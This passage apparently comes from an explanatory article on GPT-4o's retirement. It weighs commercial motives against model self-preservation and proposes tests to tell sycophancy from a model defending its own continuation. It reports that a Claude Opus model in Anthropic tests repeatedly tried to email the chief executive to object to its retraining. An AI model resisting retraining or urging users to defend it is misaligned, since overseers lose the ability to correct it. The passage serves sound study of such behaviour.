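| A commercial choice | Internal records show that revenue, cost or legal risk decided the dates | Public statements and anonymous accounts, but no internal figures |

OpenAI could clarify a lot by publishing how many subscribers cancelled before Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back, and what its staff expected the model to earn and cost afterwards. These records would cover only one company and a handful of retirements, so researchers would need similar figures from several developers to find a general pattern.

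Deliberate self-preservation is easier to test because researchers can watch what a model does. *1a3orn's Shortform* says that in tests at Anthropic, a Claude Opus model tried several times to email the company's chief executive to object to its retraining.

Researchers could test GPT-4o by simulating one user who is sad about its retirement and another who is glad. If the model encourages only the sad user to protest, it is probably just agreeing with people. It would be more worrying if it urged both users to defend it. The researchers should then repeat the test with conversations about another model's retirement, to check whether GPT-4o treats its own case differently. Outside researchers can do this with the last two API snapshots until OpenAI shuts them down, but only OpenAI can test the 2025 version that people campaigned to keep.
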